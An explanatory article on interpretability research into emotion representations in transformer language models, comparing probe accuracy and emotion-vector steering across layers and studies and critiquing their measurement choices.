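# How the Layer Matters When Reading or Adding Emotion in Transformers

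## Layers, probes and emotion vectors

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Researchers have recorded these numbers and found directions in them that correspond to emotions. Text about a frightened person shifts the numbers in one direction, and text about a contented person shifts them in another. Adding the fear direction to the numbers while the model is writing tends to make the text more fearful. Reading and adding these directions both give different results at different layers.

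None of this shows whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed study of such directions so far, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they state that their findings do not imply subjective experience.

### From a sentence to the next word

A model given the unfinished sentence "She opened the letter and her hands began to" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For simplicity, we assume each word here is one token. A lookup table called the embedding then replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers, each vector has 2,560 entries. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents the computation as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, so the example sentence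 fills nine columns.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the resulting running total the residual stream. For a single token, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

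h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l−1) is the vector that enters the layer, a(l) is the output of the attention part and m(l) the output of the feed-forward part. Applied three times, the rule gives h(3) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + a(3) + m(3), with h(0) the embedding. So whatever layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 25, unless some layer in between cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that a few components do exactly that, by adding roughly the negative of what they receive.

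The feed-forward part works on one column at a time, and attention connects the columns. At each token, attention gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It then adds to the stream a mixture of what those tokens hold, in proportion to the weights. In the example, the last token, "to", has nothing anxious about it, so the model can continue with "shake" only if attention carries information over from "letter" and "hands". In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that, to first order, a small change at one token has no effect on a later token unless a chain of attention links joins them. Hybrid models are an exception, because their state-space layers also move information between tokens.

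In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the entire input. Many studies of emotion therefore record their vectors at that token.

The unembedding comes after the final layer and is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of the last token's vector with each row, multiplying them entry by entry and summing the results. Each dot product is the score, or logit, for that row's token. Higher scores become higher probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. It then appends that token to the sentence and starts again.

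Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them usually use normalised depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of the last layer. A depth of 0 is the start of the model and 1 is the end.

### Reading a layer with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether some piece of information is present at a layer. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, keep one vector per text from the chosen layer, and train the classifier to predict the label from the vector. The language model itself stays as it was. Tak and colleagues did this with a collection of 6,800 short descriptions of events, whose writers had picked the emotion they felt from a list of 13. They kept only the descriptions for which the model's own answer matched the writer's, so their results concern cases that the model gets right. Their probe is linear:

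scores = Wᵀx + b

Here x is the recorded vector, and W and b hold a column of weights and a constant for each emotion. An emotion's score is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus its constant, and the emotion with the highest score is the prediction. Training a separate probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level. With 13 equally common emotions, random guessing is right about 7.7% of the time. If some emotions are more common than others, always guessing the most common one does better than that, so its accuracy becomes the baseline. An emotion is decodable at a layer if a probe at that layer beats chance on examples it was not trained on.

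For yes-or-no labels, many papers instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) defines it as the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one. Suppose a fear probe scores three fearful and three calm sentences, which can be paired in nine ways. If the fearful sentence has the higher score in eight of those pairs, AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

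A probe's good score can still be misleading. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which probes extracted a good deal even from networks with random weights, and others in which a probe memorised its training set. One remedy is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and subtract that score from its score on the real task. Linear probes tend to do well on this check, which is one reason to prefer them.

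Testing with shuffled labels doesn't reveal every flaw in a probe, though. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions in several kinds of dialogue, including some in which a character hides the emotion or talks about something else. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for chance. They then ran it on a large set of ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most strongly had little recognisable emotion in them. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

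### Building an emotion vector

An emotion vector is a direction in the same space of numbers, and in its usual form it needs no classifier, only averages. Imagine a model whose vectors have just two entries. Two fearful texts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two neutral texts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). (All these numbers are invented.) The fear vector is the difference of the means:

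(5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4)

Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the same direction at length 1, which is (0.6, 0.8).

The dot product of a text's activation with the vector (0.6, 0.8) measures how fearful the text is. The fearful mean, at (5, 5), scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the neutral mean scores 2. A new text at (4, 4) scores 5.6, which is much closer to the fearful score.

The fear vector can also be used to change the model's activations, by adding it to them. This is called injection or, in many papers, steering. In the toy example, adding the full fear vector to the neutral text at (3, 0) moves it to (6, 4), the position of one of the fearful texts, and raises its score from 1.8 to 6.8. Every later layer then computes from (6, 4) as if the text had produced it. The fear vector here is longer than the neutral text's own vector, which makes this injection much stronger than usual.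 Sofroniew and colleagues measure strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length at that layer, and use 0.5 in one experiment and at most 0.1 in another.

What an emotion vector contains depends heavily on which baseline is subtracted. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a method close to the toy version, subtracting the mean neutral activation from the mean emotional activation and scaling the result to length 1. A fear vector built this way probably also contains whatever fear shares with anger and joy, such as the fact that the text is emotional. For Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues instead subtracted the average over many emotions, which removes that shared part.

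The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. Without the ban, a vector for "desperate" might have captured little beyond the word itself. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer, averaging over all tokens from the 50th onward because the emotion should be apparent by then. Then they averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.

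Finally, the researchers cleaned the raw vectors, which sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed their principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They then removed from every emotion vector the top components that together explained 50% of the variance. In the toy model, if neutral texts varied mainly along the first entry, the cleaning would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). The step is a refinement, since the main findings also held for the uncleaned vectors.

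Most of their results come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way up. They did not disclose how many layers Claude has or release the stories. Hollowell (2026) therefore rebuilt the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 46 layers, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, using newly generated stories of the same design. In a hand check of 300 stories, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. The replication produced a vector of 4,608 numbers for each of 171 emotions at each layer, which anyone can inspect. Hollowell notes that Claude wrote the stories in both studies, so the vectors capture emotion as Claude renders it in fiction, which may differ from emotion in everyday writing.

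### Valence and arousal

Psychologists have long described emotions by how pleasant they are (valence) and how intense they are (arousal). Terror is unpleasant and intense, gloom is unpleasant and subdued, and serenity is pleasant and subdued. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of their 171 emotion vectors and compared them with human ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotion words. The first component explained 26% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.81 with rated pleasantness. The second explained 15% and had a correlation of 0.66 with rated arousal.

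The pattern also appears in other models, more strongly for valence than for arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the analysis on six versions of Gemma 2 and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. Some structure of this kind is unsurprising, because valence also appears in simple word embeddings made without a transformer.

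### Present, used or changeable

A researcher may want to know whether an emotion is present at a given layer, whether the model uses it there, or whether an outside intervention can change it there. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Like probes and emotion vectors, the logit lens can test whether a concept is present at a given layer. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the model stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using a refined version of the lens, they found that the top word at the last token was "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" at later layers. The lens can also be applied directly to an emotion vector. In Claude, the "desperate" vector raises the scores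 of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raises those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The lens misses anything a layer holds in a form that does not yet resemble an output word.

To find out whether the model uses the information in a layer, researchers have to change the layer's activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes one method, activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves its activations, runs it on a second input and notes the answer, then runs the second input again with one saved activation pasted in. If the answer changes, that activation matters. Tak and colleagues take activations from a description that the model labels with one emotion, paste them into a description that it labels with another, and check whether the second description now gets the first one's label. Zahedi and colleagues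 did the same with countries and capitals. When they copied the vector at "Japan" over the vector at "Russia", the answer became "Tokyo" at every layer up to 21. From layer 22 on it stayed "Moscow", because the information needed for the answer had already reached later tokens.

The same experiments show that information can be present at a token without the model using it there. In the questions about cities and states, the state was readable both at the city's name and at the last token, where the answer forms. Replacing it with another state at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model did not use it at the last token, a difference that a probe could not have detected.

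Injecting a vector can also produce an answer that the model did not work out from the prompt. Zahedi and colleagues took the unembedding's row for an unrelated capital and added it to the last token's vector. From layer 7 upward, that capital became the top prediction for at least 90% of the prompts, because the added vector stayed in the running total, almost unchanged, until the unembedding scored it.

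## The depth at which emotion can be read

Researchers usually summarize a probe's accuracy curve by naming the layer or region where emotion is strongest, but their answers vary widely. Five studies of the same model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, put the best layer anywhere from the first to beyond the twentieth of 28. Since the weights were the same, the disagreement must come from how the studies measured emotion.

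### When emotion counts as decodable

Whether emotion is decodable at layer l depends on the labelled texts, the rule that turns each text into one vector at that layer, and the type of probe. Let A(l) be the probe's accuracy on held-out texts, and let c be the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. For a given combination of texts, rule and probe, emotion is decodable at layer l if A(l) exceeds c by more than chance variation in the choice of texts would explain.

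The standard error of an accuracy p on n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n), and two standard errors is a common margin. With ten equally common emotions and 800 held-out texts, c is 10% and its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. A probe therefore passes with an accuracy a little over 12%, so a layer can pass and still be nearly useless for telling emotions apart.

Suppose such a probe scores 10, 14, 35, 57, 62, 63, 62 and 57% at layers 0 to 7 (invented numbers). Emotion first appears at layer 1, the lowest layer where accuracy is above chance. The peak is layer 5. The plateau is the run of layers whose accuracy we cannot distinguish from the peak. It covers layers 4 to 6, because the standard error near 63% is 1.7 points. Two authors could describe this same curve differently, one writing that emotion emerges at layer 1 and the other that it sits at layer 5.

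### Where accuracy levels off

Tak and colleagues ran their 13-emotion probe at every layer of ten instruction-tuned models with 16 to 42 layers. They placed each event description in a prompt that asked for the emotion, gave two solved examples and ended with "Answer:". The probe read the last token, where the model is about to name an emotion. In all ten models, accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, it stopped rising at layer 10 of 16.

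The attention weights in that model suggest why. In the early layers, the last token attends mostly to words that matter for syntax. It first attends to the emotionally important words of the description at layer 9, so before then little of their content has reached the position the probe reads.

Tak and colleagues also tested four prompt wordings on Llama 3.2 1B, with different numbers of solved examples, and got similar accuracy curves. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised accuracy considerably in the early layers, but both probes peaked near layer 10. The early layers evidently contain some emotional information that a linear probe cannot pick out. The choice of probe therefore affects where emotion first becomes detectable much more than where accuracy levels off.

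*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) used far more text, about 400,000 Reddit-style comments in seven classes (six basic emotions and neutral). A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labeled the comments and rewrote or invented about 40% of them to make the emotions clearer and the classes more even. The probe was a two-layer neural network that read the last token at five depths. The test set had equal numbers of each class, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

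| Normalised depth | Qwen3-4B: layer | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | LLaMA 3.2-3B: layer | LLaMA 3.2-3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.3% | 0 | 14.4% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 63.6% | 7 | 73.6% |
| 0.50 | 18 | 72.1% | 14 | 77.6% |
| 0.75 | 27 | 79.8% | 21 | 77.0% |
| 1 | 36 | 78.8% | 28 | 76.7% |

Emotion can be read most accurately at three-quarters of the depth of Qwen3-4B and at half the depth of LLaMA 3.2-3B. Zhang and Zhong suggest that accuracy dips at the end because the final layer is tuned to predict the next token, which leaves the emotion less distinct.

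The Qwen result is solid because accuracy rises by almost 8 points between half and three-quarters depth, while the standard error on the test set of roughly 21,000 comments is about 0.3 points. The LLaMA peak is much less certain. Layer 14 beats layer 21 by only half a point, and with nothing tested in between, the true maximum could lie anywhere from layer 8 to layer 20. Formatting made a bigger difference than the choice between those two layers. When Zhang and Zhong gave the same LLaMA model the bare comment instead of wrapping it in the chat template, final-layer accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 71.5%.

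Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each description. Cross-validation on the training texts selected layer 11, and the linear probe from that layer classified 63.6% of the 800 held-out texts correctly. Accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17, a normalised depth of 0.29 to 0.61, and fell towards the last layer.

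Layer 11 is not clearly better than the other layers in that range. Its cross-validation accuracy varied by about 2.5 points between folds, which is enough to change the ranking of neighbouring layers. Fisher's ratio, which divides the spread between the emotions' average vectors by the spread of texts within each emotion, peaked at layer 13 instead. Even there it was only 0.086, so texts about the same emotion differed from each other far more than the emotions' averages did.

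### Why the peaks disagree

Bollepally and colleagues probed the same LLaMA model that appears in Zhang and Zhong's table, and their best layers, 14 and 11, fall well within the same plateau. Other studies of this model are harder to reconcile with these results.

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, compared six ways of turning a sentence into one vector and twelve types of classifier. On a dataset with six emotions, they got their best results in the first two layers. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, sorted the vectors of 36,308 Reddit comments into 28 clusters without labels, then checked how well the clusters matched 28 human-assigned categories. In all seven models, the match was best at 0.76 to 0.94 of the depth. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, got a perfect score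 at the first layer. The table gives each paper's own layer numbers, except for Iyer and colleagues, whose range of depths it converts to layers.

| Study of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Labels | Vector | Method | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 6 | Last token, minus the mean over emotions | Linear probe | Already perfect at 0 |
| Di Palma and colleagues | 6 | Mean, maximum and minimum over tokens | Small neural network | 1 |
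| Di Palma and colleagues | 6 | Last token | Linear probe | 4 |
| Bollepally and colleagues | 10 | Mean over tokens | Linear probe | 11 |
| Zhang and Zhong | 7 | Last token | Small neural network | 14, of five tested |
| Iyer and colleagues | 28 | Last token, after a question about the emotion | Clustering | Between 22 and 26 |

The two rows from Di Palma and colleagues use the same model and texts, so they isolate the effect of which tokens the vector is drawn from. Their best probe on the last token reached 69.4%, at layer 4. Combining the mean, maximum and minimum over all tokens gave 82.2%, at layer 1. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama the gap was wider, with 68.9% at layer 4 against 86.9% at layer 0. An average over all tokens includes a telling word in the middle of a sentence from the earliest layers. The last token receives that word's content only after attention has copied it there,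 and the copy may be incomplete.

The best layer also depends on the labels. Using the last token of the same 3-billion-parameter model, Di Palma and colleagues could best tell positive from negative film reviews at layer 13, nine layers later than for the six emotions. The texts also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of how a language model makes choices that involve pain and pleasure, offers a cleaner comparison. Whether a prompt concerned pain or pleasure could be read perfectly at layers 0 and 1, but the intensity of the pain or pleasure was best predicted from activations at layers 9 to 15, a few tokens before the end of the prompt.

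Clustering is a stricter test than probing. A probe can use a direction along which the vectors hardly vary, as long as the labels line up with it. Clustering groups vectors by overall distance, so emotion must account for much of the variation to shape the groups. Iyer and colleagues scored how well the clusters matched the emotion labels, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, and the best scores were only 0.17 to 0.21. When they let the number of clusters vary, two clusters separated most clearly in every model, and these largely divided positive from negative comments. Their prompt asked the model to identify the emotion, so by the late layers the upcoming answer probably dominates the last token's vector. That would explain a late peak even if the emotion was readable earlier.

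The choice of texts can also change the shape of the curve. Tak and colleagues kept only the descriptions whose emotion the model identified correctly. Human readers identify the writer's emotion correctly about half the time in this collection, and the models did so roughly 40% of the time or more, which left at least 2,700 of the 6,800 descriptions per model. For each of these, the unembedding gives the correct emotion word the highest score of the 13. The 13 corresponding rows of the unembedding, adjusted for the rescaling that precedes it, are therefore already a perfect linear probe for the final layer. A trained probe may not find that solution, but the final layer must contain the information. This may be why Tak and colleagues saw no real decline at the end, while Zhang and Zhong did, as did Bollepally and colleagues.

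Many reported peaks are also only slightly higher than the results at other layers. On IMDB film reviews, one of their three review datasets, Di Palma and colleagues got their two best results for the 8-billion-parameter model at layer 4 (95.79% accuracy) and layer 16 (95.76%), a difference of about two reviews out of 7,000. In the smallest Llama, layers 1 and 10 tied at 78.8% on the six emotions. Twelve classifiers, six kinds of vector and 32 layers give more than 2,000 combinations for the larger model, so the best result is partly due to luck.

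Easy texts make it even harder to compare layers. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), all six models reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on text full of emotional keywords, which leaves almost no room for one layer to outperform another.

### What a score at layer 0 means

Results at layer 0 show how much the choice of measurement can affect the answer. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Zhang and Zhong report a score of 14.4% there, which is chance for seven classes. Bollepally and colleagues report 54.5%, against a chance level of 10%. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 1.0, the maximum. F1 combines how many cases of each emotion a probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts that emotion.

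Zhang and Zhong's layer 0 is the embedding, where each token's vector depends only on which token it is. Their final-layer accuracies in the depth comparison are within 0.1 points of those they report for probes on the full chat template, so they very probably used the template in the depth comparison too. The template ends with the same token for every comment, so the layer 0 probe would receive the same vector whether the comment was furious or delighted, and could only give the same answer every time. Their chance result at layer 0 would therefore follow from the set-up and be the same for any label.

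Bollepally and colleagues also started from the embedding, but averaged it over the whole description, which includes every word but ignores word order. They compared this average with a classifier that used no language model, only word counts with more weight on rarer words. The word counts scored 54.6% and the averaged embeddings 54.5%. Eleven layers later, the score was 9 points higher. So most of what their best probe could read was available from the vocabulary alone, though the layers did contribute something beyond it.

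Wang and colleagues wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events, without explicit emotion words, and gave each to the model with each of six instructions of the form "Always reply in anger." They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, using only the cases in which the reply expressed the requested emotion. Their layer 0 is the residual stream after the first layer's attention and feed-forward outputs have been added, which is h(1) in the notation used earlier. By that point the last token has already attended once to the instruction, including the emotion word.

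They then took the six vectors for each event and subtracted their mean. A small invented example shows how much this can change:

| Event | Instruction | Recorded vector | After subtracting the event's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Anger | (9.00, 2.01) | (0, 0.01) |
| First | Happiness | (9.00, 1.99) | (0, −0.01) |
| Second | Anger | (4.00, 7.01) | (0, 0.01) |
| Second | Happiness | (4.00, 6.99) | (0, −0.01) |

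On a plot of the recorded vectors, the two events would be clearly separated, but the two instructions would overlap. The subtraction removes the differences between the events, so the instructions separate perfectly, although the difference between them is as small as before. The real data look similar. In the plots by Wang and colleagues, the raw vectors for the six emotions overlap at layer 0 and begin to form distinct clusters only at layer 9. By layer 12, anger lies near disgust and sadness near fear.

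The perfect score therefore shows that a trace of the instruction has reached the last token after one layer. The prompt names the emotion, so the score is not evidence that the model has inferred an emotion from a description. The subtraction also requires the same event under all six instructions, which isn't available for ordinary text.

### Early accuracy from surface cues

A high score in the early layers may have nothing to do with emotion. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) studied jealousy of someone who does better than oneself, in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It also studied two conditions that contribute to this jealousy: the other person's superiority and how much one cares about the activity. For each condition, it used 200 pairs of short scenarios meant to differ only in that condition. In one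 pair about superiority, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer is either excellent or just as bad.

Shou and Guan followed each scenario with a question and the start of an answer, such as "The level of advantage is", and recorded the vector at the last token. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for the low versions from the average for the high versions, much as one builds an emotion vector. They then checked how often the high version in held-out pairs had the larger dot product with this direction, which would be half the time by chance.

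Accuracy fluctuated severely in the early layers, rose in the middle and settled near 100% in the middle-to-late layers. In the two larger Gemma models, accuracy for some concepts also peaked in the very early layers. The directions from those early layers performed poorly when Shou and Guan applied them to later layers. They suspect that the early directions had picked up surface features such as sentence length.

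Length could plausibly affect the last token's representation this early. Attention weights sum to 1, so a longer scenario leaves a smaller share for each of its tokens, which changes the mixture the last token receives. In the talent-show pair, the sentence about the bad performer is two words longer than the one about the excellent performer. If the low versions tend to be longer in the other pairs too, a direction that tracks length would rank most pairs correctly without any information about superiority.

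The failure to transfer is limited evidence for this suspicion, however, because a later layer could hold the same information in a different direction. An early probe would then fail there even if it had detected something real. Pairs matched exactly for length would test the suspicion more directly. Until someone runs that test, an isolated early peak, with poor accuracy in the layers just after it, is better treated as a sign of a possible problem with the texts than as evidence that the model represents jealousy at that layer.

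### A plateau from the middle layers onwards

Across these comparisons, there is no single layer where emotion first becomes readable or where accuracy peaks. In the same model, emotion can first be readable at the embedding or at some layer above it, depending on whether one averages over the tokens. But when researchers read the last token of a prompt that asks about an emotion, or of a chat template wrapped around an emotional text, linear or nearly linear probes approach their best accuracy somewhere between the middle and three-quarters of the depth. After that, accuracy changes by only about a point, or the available curves show no significant gain.

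The plateau starts at a depth of about 0.6 in Tak and colleagues' Llama 3.2 1B. In Zhang and Zhong's data, it starts by 0.5 in LLaMA 3.2-3B and by 0.75 in Qwen3-4B. Shou and Guan's middle-to-late layers fit this pattern. The results in *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) also fit. Standard models in that paper separated positive from negative text best at depths of 0.50 to 0.67, and AUC varied by at most 0.02 within that range.

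There are exceptions. In the same work, models distilled from reasoning models peaked at a relative depth of 0.86 or later and did much worse at mid-depth, so the plateau can start late in models with a different training history. On bare sentences without a question, Di Palma and colleagues got their best last-token results for six emotions at layers 4 to 7, which is early in all but the smallest of their three models. Bollepally and colleagues averaged over tokens and got a curve that started high, rose modestly to the middle and then declined.

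For most instruction-tuned models, a researcher who wants to read emotion at the end of a prompt can start about two-thirds of the way through the layers, where the Claude study also took most of its measurements. Moving a few layers in either direction will usually matter less than changing the prompt format or the texts.

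## Emotion words and emotional meaning at different depths

A probe that predicts emotion well at two-thirds of a model's depth could be detecting any of several things. Suppose a user writes, "I'm not sad about the divorce. I threw a party." The probe might be detecting the word "sad", the presence of any emotion at all, the relief that the user probably feels, or the warmth of the reply that the model is about to write.

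Most collections of labelled text can't separate these possibilities, because people who write "I was furious" usually were furious. Two studies used texts that can separate them. One removed the emotion words, and the other changed only a word or a number in the prompt.

### Emotional text without emotion words

For *Whether, Not Which*, the clinical psychologist Michael Keeman wrote 96 vignettes that convey an emotion without naming it. One about grief describes a kitchen table with two places, an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photo and a small urn. The vignettes cover eight emotions (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance), with four for each emotion in each of three areas of life. Another 96 texts describe unemotional events in the same areas. For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts, ten per emotion, from the collection of event descriptions that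 Tak and colleagues used. These contain words such as "devastated" and "furious".

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), which describes an enlarged version of the dataset, prints one matched pair in full. In the rage version, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on six withdrawals. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%, the brother only co-signed the account, and the father uses his phone to check the fund online. The versions are 82 and 81 words long.

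The original study tested three models, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Keeman used the same prompt format as Tak and colleagues, and the probes read the vector at the final colon. The two solved examples in the prompt contained emotion words, but removing them barely changed the results in the one model where Keeman tried it.

| Model | Layers | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words: layer where AUROC levels off | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words: best AUROC | Which of eight emotions, without emotion words: best AUROC |
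|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 16 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 16 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 32 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 32 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 42 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 42 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

The probe separating emotional from neutral text reached an AUROC of 1.000, though one of the paper's figures for the last model is 0.999. It reached this score at a normalised depth of 0.09 to 0.38, well before the plateau in most of the earlier accuracy curves. Keeman calls this ability "affect reception" and concludes that it does not depend on emotion words.

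The result rules out a probe that only detects words like "furious", but a text without emotion words can still contain words that tend to appear in emotional situations. In the enlarged dataset, Keeman scored every text with VADER, a tool that adds up positive and negative ratings of individual words. The vignettes scored significantly more negative than their neutral versions, even though none of the strongly rated words, such as "death", "died" and "wrong", named an emotion. VADER's result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, so this word list explains only part of the separation. A classifier trained on word counts, like the one Bollepally and colleagues used, would be a harder test.

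Another possible confound is vividness. The vignettes are more richly detailed than their neutral counterparts, so the probe might have learned to detect vivid writing instead of emotion. To check this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid texts with no emotional content, about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks, and ran the trained probe on them at layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On average the probe gave them a 4% probability of being emotional, compared with 99.9% for the vignettes. The highest probability for any of the 24 texts was 34%, for a description of a salt flat.

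This is good evidence about layer 10, but in that model the AUROC had already levelled off at layer 4. At layer 0, the vivid texts got an average probability of 32%, and some scored above 50%. The average did not fall below 17% until layer 7, so the probe probably still partly confused vividness with emotion at layer 4. Keeman describes layer 0 as the token embeddings, but the scores at the final colon varied between texts, so layer 0 very likely includes one round of attention, as it does in the work of Wang and colleagues. The colon would then hold a rough mixture of the words in the text, which fits Keeman's view that the probe at this depth works much like a word count.

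The control also covers only one model, and its texts have no human stakes or relationships, so a probe that responded to vivid scenes about people in trouble would pass it. But such a probe may come close to detecting that "something emotional is happening", since trouble between people is a large part of what makes the vignettes emotional.

### Telling which emotion it is

Without emotion words, the probes were worse at telling the eight emotions apart. AUROC fell by 1 to 7%, with the largest drops in the 1-billion-parameter models. The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which is the chance level for accuracy, whereas random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Relative to 0.5, the smallest instruction-tuned model lost about 13% of its margin over chance, and the best model lost about 2%.

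Some of this loss may be unrelated to emotion words, because crowdworkers wrote the comparison texts about events in their own lives, while a psychologist wrote the vignettes in the third person. But other evidence also suggests that identifying which emotion a text conveys is harder than detecting that it is emotional. When Keeman gave the enlarged dataset to an ordinary emotion classifier, the classifier rated the vignettes as more emotional than their neutral versions, but named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words.

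Probes trained on one set of texts also worked on the other. Probes trained on the vignettes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words, compared with 0.81 to 0.94 in the opposite direction. The two kinds of text evidently share some emotion directions, and a probe trained on texts with emotion words learns to depend on those words.

*Whether, Not Which* infers from the gap between the two tasks that one mechanism detects emotional significance early and a separate one assigns a category later. But a single process could produce the same gap. Deciding between two classes is easier than deciding among eight, and the two-way probe had 96 examples per class, against 12 per emotion for the eight-way probe. If one representation of emotion gradually became more distinct with depth, the easier task would reach its maximum accuracy at an earlier layer than the harder one. The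 results are therefore stronger evidence that emotional significance becomes readable before the specific emotion than that separate mechanisms handle the two.

The small number of texts also weakens Keeman's test of whether the models grouped the vignettes by emotion or by topic. The test checked whether grief over a death resembled grief over a ruined career more than it resembled rage. None of the 48 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, but with four vignettes per combination, the test had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so the result is inconclusive. In four of the six models, the vectors clustered more by which set a text came from than by its emotion.

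### Peak layers at the ceiling

Keeman also probed the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts separately, using the texts with emotion words. The scores peaked at a normalised depth of 0.43 to 0.75 for attention outputs and 0.43 to 0.97 for feed-forward outputs. Keeman suggests that attention gathers the emotional information and the feed-forward parts then process it. This is plausible because only attention can bring information from the description to the final colon.

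The peaks are weak evidence for it, though, because these easy texts leave little room for scores to differ between layers. Each model's score is an average over five rounds of testing, with 16 texts in each round, two per emotion. If the paper computed AUROC in the usual way, comparing each emotion with the other seven and averaging, then each emotion contributes 2 × 14 = 28 pairs per round, each pairing a text that has the emotion with one that doesn't. That makes 28 × 8 × 5 = 1,120 pairs in total, so a single pair in the wrong order lowers the average by about 0.001, enough to account for the difference between a peak of 1.000 at one layer and a score of 0.999 at the next.

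The peaks for the residual stream look just as arbitrary. In Llama-3-8B, the base model peaks at layer 18 and the instruction-tuned model at layer 32, both with a score of 1.000. Testing whether attention comes first would require a harder set of texts.

### What a patch carries over

Keeman used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. He copied the vector at the final colon from a text with emotion words into the run on a vignette. When the two texts had the same emotion, the patch succeeded in 7 of 8 pairs at the best layer in each of the three models with tabulated results. When they had different emotions, such as rage and grief, it succeeded in all 17 pairs.

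*Whether, Not Which* treats the higher rate for different emotions as the key result. It suggests that the patch carries over only a signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then infers the right emotion from the vignette. But one failed pair accounts for the difference between the two rates, and a single failure placed at random among the 25 pairs would fall in the smaller group 32% of the time.

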